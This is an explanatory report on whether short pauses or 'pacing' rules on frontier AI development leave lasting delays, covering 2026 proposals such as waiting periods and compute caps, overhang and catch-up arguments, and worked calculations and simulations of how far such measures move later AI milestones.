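# Whether short moratoriums on AI development have lasting effects on the technology's trajectory

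## What a short moratorium is and what would count as a lasting effect

A moratorium on AI development is a temporary halt to a specified part of the work of building more capable AI. A government can order one, or developers can adopt one themselves. A short moratorium lasts anywhere from weeks to a few years. The idea became widely known in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2026 it returned in a milder form called pacing, which means slowing the arrival of more capable AI without stopping development altogether.

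People who favour a short halt usually hope its effects will outlast it, for example that dangerous capabilities will arrive later or that researchers will know more about controlling AI by then. Critics expect developers to make up the lost time, or a rival to take the lead. Who is right depends first on which activities stop.

### What drives progress, and what a halt can stop

Progress in AI depends on a few inputs that reinforce one another. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get the same capability from less compute. Researchers find those methods largely by running experiments, which also use compute. Money from investors and customers pays for all of this. AI itself has recently become an input, because it now does part of the research. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive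 of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build its successors. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy slows AI only if it cuts one of these inputs or makes developers use them less efficiently. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. Most of the rest is idle or runs misuse filters.

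Developers also train each model in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large and varied body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A moratorium could cover one of these stages, all research on capabilities, or a step before or after training.

| Target of the halt | What stops | What carries on |
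|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | New base models | RL training on existing models, experiments, chip purchases |
| RL training | New skills gained through practice | Pretraining, so better base models are waiting when the halt ends |
| All capability research | Training runs, experiments and most algorithmic progress | Chip production, sales of existing models |
| Use of new models to build later ones | The newest source of research labour | Research by people and older models |
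| Public release | Revenue from the new model and outside use of it | Research inside the company, including research with the unreleased model |
| Chip supply | Growth in compute | Research on existing chips, including the search for cheaper methods |

Narrow halts leave obvious workarounds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a pretrained model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki counts advances outside pretraining among the idea's weaknesses. A ban on using the newest model for research has a similar gap, since researchers can continue with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026) describe that model as only slightly behind in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

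Even the broadest halt would let some AI development continue. Suppose a government made companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The companies could not train new frontier models (the most capable ones), but they might still stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Stockpiled data, unused chips and untested ideas create what people in the field call an overhang, which is capability that developers could gain quickly once the halt ended.

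### The proposals of 2026

The current round began in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatures at launch, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed. The signatories wanted the option of gaining time, but were not calling for a moratorium. They described competition as the obstacle, because it discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

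Within about a week the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had drafted four options that the United States could adopt without waiting for anyone else:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.
2. Minimum shares of compute, for instance 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A limit on which models may help with AI research, for instance only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
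4. A ceiling on risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors making the estimate.

The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can put one of the other rules in place, and it would choose either the second or the third, not both. Under the second option, a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because the duty to publish means that a company that used that compute to make its models more capable would hand the results to its competitors. The group's members agree on pacing aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, their name for AI that fully automates software engineering, but disagree about whether to start sooner.

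Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies and governments in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones, that is, making them reliably pursue what people intend.

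Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It proposed risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to hold back models whose capabilities outpace their safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

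Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the waiting period is a small moratorium on one use of one model, and it starts again with each new model. Part of the disagreement is over words. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses "pacing" for anything that delays when developers reach a given level of capability, which would include a full stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, considers the term vague enough to cover many different policies. It wants the government to set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and, if companies cross them, to steer resources towards safety work and wider use of existing AI.

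Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September call, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) also reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control the outcome, and that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused US organisations of fearmongering. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington dismissed the call as a hoax.

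Other critics agree that there is a danger but object to the proposed remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing slightly while driving through fog near a precipice, when the driver ought to stop. The AI Futures Project has also moved towards stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, takes nearly the opposite view of a pause, arguing that halting and later resuming from a worse position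 looks like a blunder, whereas adjusting the speed as conditions change might work if someone could specify what it involved.

### What could be left afterwards

If an index of AI capability rises 14 points a year, a complete six-month stop leaves it 7 points lower than it would have been. The delay is lasting if the old rate then resumes, because the gap never closes and every later milestone arrives six months late.

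If progress runs at 21 points a year after the restart, the field gains 7 points a year on its counterfactual path, the course it would have followed without the halt. The gap closes in a year, which is full catch-up. If the faster rate lasts only six months, half the gap closes and a three-month delay remains. If it lasts two years, the field overshoots and ends 7 points above the old trend, at a level it would otherwise have reached six months later.

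Few real halts are complete. If the halted activity supplied only half of the field's progress, a six-month halt leaves the index 3.5 points below its old trend rather than 7. The old trend may also have been about to steepen. A gap of 7 points equals a delay of six months when the index rises 14 points a year, but only three months when it rises 28. Because the delay can shrink while the gap in points stays the same, it is safer to compare dates.

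Some lasting effects would be changes of direction that do not show up in the index. The field could return to its old speed but work on different things, in different places or by different methods. For example, a halt to pretraining might push researchers into RL training, and some might stay there after the halt ended.

A short moratorium can also change which developers are ahead. US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei's November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that stopped alone for six months could easily lose its place. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the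 whole country halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on the US advantage in chips, which is about ninefold by computing power, and expects it to matter more as AI takes over research.

Many advocates care most about how much safety work researchers have done by the time a given capability arrives. This can change even if the arrival date does not. If safety research continues through a six-month halt and capabilities then catch up completely, the capability arrives on its original date, with more safety research done by then. This can also happen without a halt. In Gan's (2026) model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company that takes extra safety compute from its customers does not change when its capabilities arrive, while one that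 takes it from capability research delays them.

However, catch-up gives researchers less time with each new generation of models. At 21 points a year, the field crosses a 14-point stretch in eight months instead of twelve. If researchers learn most from the newest models, as Amodei's argument about 2023 implies, the months they gain before the restart may be less valuable than the months they lose after it.

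### Why the counterfactual path is hard to observe

Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without a pause, so the usual substitute is to extend the earlier trend. But observers disagree about what that trend is. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend. The research group Epoch AI, however, saw no recent speedup in its independent tests as of August 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

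The choice of trend can reverse the conclusion. Suppose progress on the index was about to speed up from 14 to 21 points a year anyway, just as a six-month halt began. After the restart, the index rises at 21 points a year, and a year later it is back on the old 14-point line. An observer who extended that line would report that the field had fully caught up, but the field is still six months behind where it would have been without the halt, and will stay so.

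The timing of a moratorium makes its lasting effects harder to isolate. Developers tend to pause for a reason, such as an alarming incident or a safety problem they want to fix, and the same reason can change their staffing, security and research plans. If they know a halt is coming, they can also rush work through beforehand. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of these effects would look like results of the halt.

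Researchers cannot observe the same world both with and without a moratorium, so they estimate its effects indirectly. They can reason from a mechanism, such as chips accumulating during a pause, to predict the direction of an effect, but rarely its size. They can also simulate AI development with and without the pause. This gives an exact difference, but the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about how compute and AI labour turn into progress. Pauses that AI companies and governments have imposed show how people behave during one, but these are few and brief, and most are too recent to show much about what happens afterwards. Moratoriums in biology and arms control can be studied over decades, but the technologies in those fields did not help to design their own successors.

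Econometric studies come closest to observing what would have happened without a pause, because they compare researchers whose work stopped with similar researchers who kept going. But these studies measure the effects on people who fell behind while the rest of their field moved on. A halt across the whole AI industry would leave no such comparison group.

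## The argument that progress catches up when a pause ends

A familiar objection to a short pause is that developers would soon recover the lost ground once it ended. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The pause stops large training runs.
2. Chipmakers keep selling more and better chips, and companies keep building data centres.
3. Researchers keep finding better methods.
4. The pause ends all at once.
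5. Developers can quickly turn the stored compute and ideas into a much more capable model.

If all five hold, capability stays flat during the pause and then jumps to about the level it would have reached anyway.

Scott Alexander gave a well-known version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. He thought a six-month pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models on which to test new methods, but would not slow hardware at all. Afterwards companies would rush to train on the better chips, and AI would advance in "one giant jump". Alexander preferred gradual progress because it lets developers find and fix faults in relatively simple systems first. He also reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for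 their next big run, in which case a six-month ban would not stop any runs.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argued in the same debate that a pause would backfire, worried more about how it would end. Belrose expected political pressure to lift the pause to grow as countries outside it caught up, and thought governments would struggle to lift it gradually. Belrose feared this would cause a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable before anyone can study the intermediate systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose also thought that alignment researchers needed advanced models to experiment on and that earlier work without them had led the field into dead ends.

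### Achieving little and doing harm

Alexander and Belrose concluded that a pause could make matters worse, while other critics conclude only that it would achieve little. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates these claims because the second needs much less support. A pause achieves little if developers catch up afterward. To do harm, it must also be true that researchers learn most of what they need from models close to the dangerous level, and that progress rebounds so fast that they have done less safety work by the time AI reaches that level than they would have without a pause.

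The post adds that if dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause delays it, whatever happens later. The objection tends to leave out this benefit, which matters more to people who expect such systems within months than to people who expect them in decades.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that rapid progress follows a pause only if the pause ends suddenly and progress can then largely return to where it would have been. To examine whether progress can return, AI Impacts contrasts a simple model in which it catches up fully with one in which it stays behind by the length of the pause. The group thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. The answer depends partly on which inputs the pause stops.

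### A worked example

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain from better methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 4-fold a year over the last decade and uses a 3-fold yearly gain for algorithms, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) support the algorithmic figure. They come from language-model training, image classification and the price of running models, and work out at 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

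Suppose a model's capability depends only on effective compute, and governments stop all large training runs for six months. At normal rates, compute doubles in that time and algorithms improve 1.73-fold, so effective compute grows about 3.5-fold. If only the large runs stop, the next run can use all of that growth. If that run takes three months, it produces, nine months after the halt began, the same model developers would have had on that date anyway, so the lasting delay is close to zero.

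If algorithmic progress stops as well, developers return with twice the compute but the old methods, which leaves them behind where they would have been without the pause by a factor of 1.73. At a growth rate of 12-fold a year, they need 12 × ln 1.73 / ln 12, or about 2.7 months, to grow by that factor. Without the pause, the field would have kept growing at the same rate, so the 2.7-month delay is permanent. If compute growth also stops, the delay is the full six months.

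| What the six-month halt stops | Growth in effective compute during the halt | Jump with the next run, in months of normal progress | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3.5-fold | 6 | About zero |
| Large runs and algorithmic progress | 2-fold | 3.3 | 2.7 months |
| Large runs and compute growth | 1.7-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 months |
| Large runs, algorithmic progress and compute growth | None | 0 | 6 months |

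In every row, the jump and the lasting delay add up to six months, so the stronger one complaint about a pause is, the weaker the other. The jump is largest when developers fully make up for the halt. If there is no jump, they remain six months behind where they would have been without the pause.

The 2.7-month delay depends on how much of the field's growth comes from algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5-fold growth for training compute and 2-fold to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. These rates would put the delay between 1.8 and 3.2 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 60-fold a year. With 4-fold growth in compute, that rate would make the delay 4.5 months.

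The example also assumes that each input either continues at full speed or stops completely, that the old growth rate returns after the pause, and that a larger training run works on the first attempt. Critics of the overhang argument mostly dispute these assumptions.

### Whether chips keep arriving

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress depends on. Companies would spend less on designing and making chips, and fewer people would enter the field. Compute would then grow more slowly than in the example.

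A halt to large runs alone appears to have little effect on current demand for compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. In Larsen and Dean's example split, capability research takes 64% of a developer's compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) puts final training runs at about 10% of the compute that developers use for research and development. Multiplying these rough figures suggests that a halt to final runs would free at most 3% of the world's AI compute, while a halt to all capability research at the leading companies would free up to a third. The companies could use much of that compute to serve customers and move it back to research later, so chips can form part of an overhang without sitting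 idle.

Future demand is harder to judge. AI Impacts points out that AI progress, and the promise of more, attracts the investment that pays for later progress. Investors who expected a six-month halt to end on time would have little reason to cancel a data centre that would run for years, but they might hold back if they suspected that governments would extend the halt.

A cut in orders would also take time to affect compute growth. According to Epoch AI, each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's compute adds roughly a year to the time needed to build it. Companies would therefore have ordered much of the compute that arrives during a six-month halt before the halt began, and a fall in orders would slow growth mainly after the restart. That slowdown would still add to the delay. If the second halt in the table also led to six months of 2-fold instead of 4-fold compute growth across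 the field, and nobody made up the difference later, the lasting delay would rise from 2.7 to 4.3 months.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sharp jump, because it showed that hardware was a bottleneck. But the shortage also counts against the claim that demand would fall. When buyers are queueing for chips, the next buyer takes the place of a company that drops out, and the factories keep running at capacity.

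### Whether researchers can progress without large runs

Most published evidence suggests that researchers can find many new methods without large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each improvement's original paper. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, although researchers still needed many chips to test some of them.

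*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite its developers' hardware constraints.

These findings support the third premise, but Barnett's method counts only the experiments reported in the original papers. It leaves out failed attempts, most later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, and everything companies keep secret. Compute requirements are also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. Barnett projected that by 2028 a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

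*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the benefit of better algorithms depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade, but for very small models the gain could be as little as 20-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, accounts for 72% of the gains that the paper measured, on a logarithmic scale. Small experiments can therefore understate the value of an idea, so researchers limited to them during a pause might overlook their best ideas, or find afterward that some were worth more than they had thought. The finding also complicates the worked example, which multiplies compute and algorithms as if neither affected the other.

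Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause substantially reduces capability research and the compute available for experiments. He adds that AI systems doing AI research could speed it up instead. Existing models could still do that research during a halt to large training runs. If algorithmic progress ran at half speed during such a halt, and compute grew as usual, the lasting delay would be about 1.3 months.

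### How fast developers could use what they had stored

Even with the chips and the ideas in place, developers have to make a larger training run work. AI Impacts argues that they learn from each run, so a very large one goes better if they completed one a tenth of its size a year earlier. A paused company also goes without the revenue, recruits and usage data that a new model would have brought, and it cannot use that model to speed up its research. AI Impacts concludes that these feedback loops make full catch-up less realistic than the simple model implies. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that many steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so working through a backlog could take nearly as long as the same work would have taken without a pause.

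These objections weaken the case for catch-up more after a long halt than after a short one. If the compute available for training grows 4-fold a year, the first run after a six-month halt would use only twice as much as the largest run possible when the halt began. Developers normally achieve that increase in six months, so they could recover easily, but little growth would have accumulated. After a three-year halt, the first run would use 64 times as much compute, and nobody would have experience with runs of the sizes in between.

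Some of the most alarming overhang estimates concern long restrictions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) considers an international deal that slows AI for years while companies accumulate compute and new algorithms that the deal forbids them to use. Forethought estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, a period of runaway AI progress would pass 25 times faster than it would have at the outset. If the deal collapsed in 2040, it would pass about 600 times faster, enough to compress a year into less than a day.

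History provides little evidence on whether progress catches up after a pause or stays delayed. A good analogue would be a technology whose main input kept growing until an outside event paused it, and AI Impacts doubts that one exists. Formal models can at least show what follows from given assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a model in which a lab whose compute grows during a pause recovers part of the lost time, because it passes later milestones faster.

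### Whether the limit ends suddenly

The fourth premise concerns policy more than technology. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit could end abruptly: an expiry date passes, the government changes its mind after a rival's breakthrough, or a court strikes the limit down. A pause with a fixed end date is the most predictable of these, and the 2023 open letter proposed one. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling to plan for its replacement, such as safety audits of large training runs or a limit that rises in steps.

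Carlsmith wants regulators to apply safety standards at each new level of capability and let developers continue once they meet them, and rejects the idea of a single pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race resumes as before. Under these standards, developers could not put everything they had accumulated during a pause into a single training run.

In the worked example, suppose the government lifts the halt on large runs gradually, letting training runs grow only fast enough for the field to advance at one and a half times its usual speed. Developers then take a year to make up the lost six months, instead of making them up with their next model. Milestones during that year still arrive late, but the delay shrinks as the year goes on. Gradual lifting therefore makes the jump less abrupt and adds some temporary delay, but the field returns to its old path unless the limit continues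 to hold it back.

The stored compute also makes a gradual lifting of the pause harder to sustain. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a larger overhang increases what a company or country can gain by breaking the limit, and lets more of them afford to try. In simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two years of growing compute during a mutual pause cut the time a follower would need to catch up with the leader from 12 months to less than 6. These effects give Belrose's worry about political pressure an economic basis, although most of the growth in compute happens over years rather than during a six-month halt.

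### When in the process the pause comes

The argument that a pause does harm depends mainly on timing. Safety researchers may learn more in a month with models that are nearly dangerous than in a month with today's. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the period when models are nearly dangerous the critical window, and argues that a pause that ends before the window opens does not lengthen it. If progress is still catching up when the window opens, researchers get less time in it than they would have had without a pause.

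The worked example assumes that the critical window covers a 12-fold rise in effective compute, which normally takes a year, and ignores the length of each training run. If a halt to large runs begins three months before the field would have entered the window, progress jumps by six months when the halt ends, to a point three months inside the window. Researchers then have nine months in the window instead of twelve, and they have spent the halt working with weaker models. They lose six months of the window if the halt begins just before it, and none if the halt begins at least six months before, because the jump is then over by the time the window opens. If the halt also stops algorithmic progress, the jump is only 3.3 months, so researchers lose about a week and a half when the halt begins three months early.

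*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the rebound is unlikely to be so quick. By its reasoning, a pause reduces the time researchers have only if developers use up the overhang much faster than AI would otherwise have passed through the critical period. Many people who worry about overhangs expect that period to last a couple of years at most, so the rebound would have to take months. This is a strong reply for a long pause, after which developers would have many steps to work through in sequence. It is weaker for a six-month halt to large training runs, because a single run may be enough to use up the overhang, though researchers would then lose at most six months.

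An abrupt rise could also be dangerous for reasons other than the lost research time. In Gan's model, faster catch-up could add risk if doubling the speed of an advance more than doubles its danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also includes a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

If time near the end is worth the most, developers could save the pause until then. Alexander calls this a surgical pause: they stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use whatever lead they have over less careful rivals. He acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten that nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the lead is. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead favors a limit on research compute that developers notice before AI is close to dangerous and that regulators can tighten as evidence comes in. It also warns that staying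 at that stage is risky, because nearly dangerous models attract thieves and malicious users.

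## Simulations of how far a pause moves later milestones

The most detailed recent simulations of a pause come from the AI Futures Project. In December 2026, Lifland published the group's projections for the measures in Amodei's November essay.

The projections use two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, fully automates AI research, meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work. The group calls the period between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI "takeoff".

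A single six-week delay to pretraining, such as the one Anthropic has announced, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Waiting periods postpone them much longer. Gould and Bostock ran the group's takeoff model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
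|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60- to 90-day wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could still use smaller improvements immediately. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by applying the rule to a whole family of models as soon as any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

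The simulated waiting periods also stay in force until AI reaches the milestones, so the delays in the table don't account for any catch-up after a government repeals the rule.

### Why a standing rule moves dates further

Both sets of figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which capability depends on effective compute, meaning a developer's accumulated training compute adjusted for software efficiency. Software efficiency rises with research effort, which combines compute for experiments, coding labour and "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and develops better taste, which speeds up further software improvements. This feedback loop is limited because improvements become harder to find and because experiments need compute, which grows along a fixed forecast.

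The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute each milestone takes. For the Automated Coder, the group originally extrapolated from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this method has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

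When pretraining is delayed by six weeks, most of the research loop keeps running, and the postponed run can use whatever researchers find in the meantime. Later milestones therefore slip by only about 6% of that time, or two and a half days.

Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the model's structure is one reason to agree. The model multiplies accumulated training compute by today's software efficiency, so each new method raises the value of all past training, as if old runs had used the method from the start. In reality, a developer has to use compute for new training to benefit from a new method, so missing a run causes a longer delay than the model implies.

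A waiting period instead slows research by making researchers work with a model that is 60 days old. The size of the slowdown depends on how fast models are improving. Gan uses an equation in which capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Takeoff normally lasts 18 months, and the best model at the end makes research ten times as fast as the best model at the start, for the same compute. If frontier capability has risen by d since the researchers' current model appeared, their work runs at 10^(−d) of the speed the newest model would allow.

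At the start of takeoff, the frontier moves about 0.03 in two months, so a two-month lag slows research by about 6%. In the last two months of takeoff, it moves about 0.40, and the same lag would slow research by 60%. A fixed lag therefore slows research more as AI accelerates. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of its proposed nine-month lag, because the lag has the most effect where takeoff is fast and therefore riskier.

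Takeoff speed also explains why the models give different estimates of how much delay a lag produces. In Gan's scenario, a 21-month lag delays milestones by at most 12 months, or 0.6 months for each month of lag. In the AI Futures Model, a 60-day wait delays top-expert-dominating AI by about 1.8 times the length of the wait. The AI Futures group expects a much faster takeoff than the 18 months Gan uses, so each month of waiting leaves a model further behind the frontier than it would in Gan's scenario.

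Even so, the delay is much smaller than the sum of the waits. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, follow the start of recursive self-improvement. If all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be 12 weeks. The simulations give a delay of four or five weeks because research continues with the previous model during each wait.

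Caps on research compute take effect sooner than deployment lags. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would remove more than three quarters of its research compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining the two policies, because the cap works immediately and the lag works later in takeoff.

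According to the AI Futures Project, earlier pacing adds more time before the Automated Coder milestone and less time to takeoff itself. That is a disadvantage if most of the danger comes during takeoff.

### Retracing the old path with less compute

Gan's equations show what happens when a complete halt to capability research ends and compute has grown in the meantime, a case none of these projections covers. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

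A lab's total compute, K(t), doubles every six months, so after t months K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/6). The lab devotes a share x of this compute to capability research. Its progress depends on the research compute, x × K(t), and on the capability of its best model, which helps with the research.

Now compare a lab that starts immediately with one that starts 12 months late from the same capability:

1. The prompt lab uses half its compute for research. After u months of work, its research compute is ½ × K(u).
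2. After u months of work, the late lab is at month 12 + u. Its total compute is K(12 + u) = 4 × K(u), because compute has doubled twice more.
3. If the late lab uses one eighth of its compute for research, its research compute is ⅛ × 4 × K(u) = ½ × K(u), the same as the prompt lab's.
4. Both labs began with equally capable models and have had the same research compute at every stage, so they advance at the same rate and reach every milestone after the same amount of work.

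Gan calls this the replay identity. After a delay of τ months, the lab needs 2^(−τ/6) times its old research share to reach every milestone exactly τ months late, which leaves far more compute for other uses. In the example, the lab has seven eighths of a stock four times as large for everything except capability research, or seven times what it had for those uses before the delay.

The identity holds however strongly AI speeds up AI research, because both labs have equally good models at each stage. But it requires compute to keep growing during the pause and the lab to accept the smaller share afterwards. A lab in a race might prefer to go back to one half.

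If it does, the late lab begins with four times as much research compute as the prompt lab had. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so the late lab starts out working twice as fast and makes up part of the lost time. Because research speed doubles every 12 months, the total research effort accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Takeoff without a pause lasts 18 months, so it takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, units of effort. With a pause during the first 12 months, the total by month t is 2^(t/12) − 2, which reaches 1.83 in month 23.2. The year-long pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by about five months.

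The same formula gives the result for other pauses:

| Length of pause | Month of takeoff in which it begins | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 12 | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 12 | 9.3 months |

A pause later in takeoff leaves a longer delay because the lab has less time left to catch up. The delay shrinks from one milestone to the next as the lab catches up. After a year-long pause at the start, a milestone originally due in month 6 arrives 9.3 months late, and one due in month 12 arrives 7 months late. Measuring the delay at a milestone soon after the restart would therefore overstate the pause's lasting effect.

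Compute may not keep doubling every six months. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth to slow soon because investors would expand in smaller steps now that the sums required were so large and the returns so uncertain. If compute doubled only once a year and takeoff still took 18 months without a pause, the year-long pause at the start would leave a delay of 7.6 months instead of 5.2. If compute did not grow, the delay would be the full 12 months.

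### When compute slows or shrinks

A moratorium that reduced orders for chips, or one aimed at chips directly, would work differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates its effect on time horizon. This is METR's measure of the length of software task an AI agent can complete, expressed as the time the task would take a person. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

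Whitfill and colleagues' model has two equations. In one, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. In the other, algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments, though ideas may become harder to find. Over time, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so both sources of progress depend on compute. Because time horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate over the period, they conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizon, lengthening a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months. If the number of researchers kept growing at its old rate, the growth rate of time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

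Small differences in compute growth add up to long delays. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI will first be able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend.

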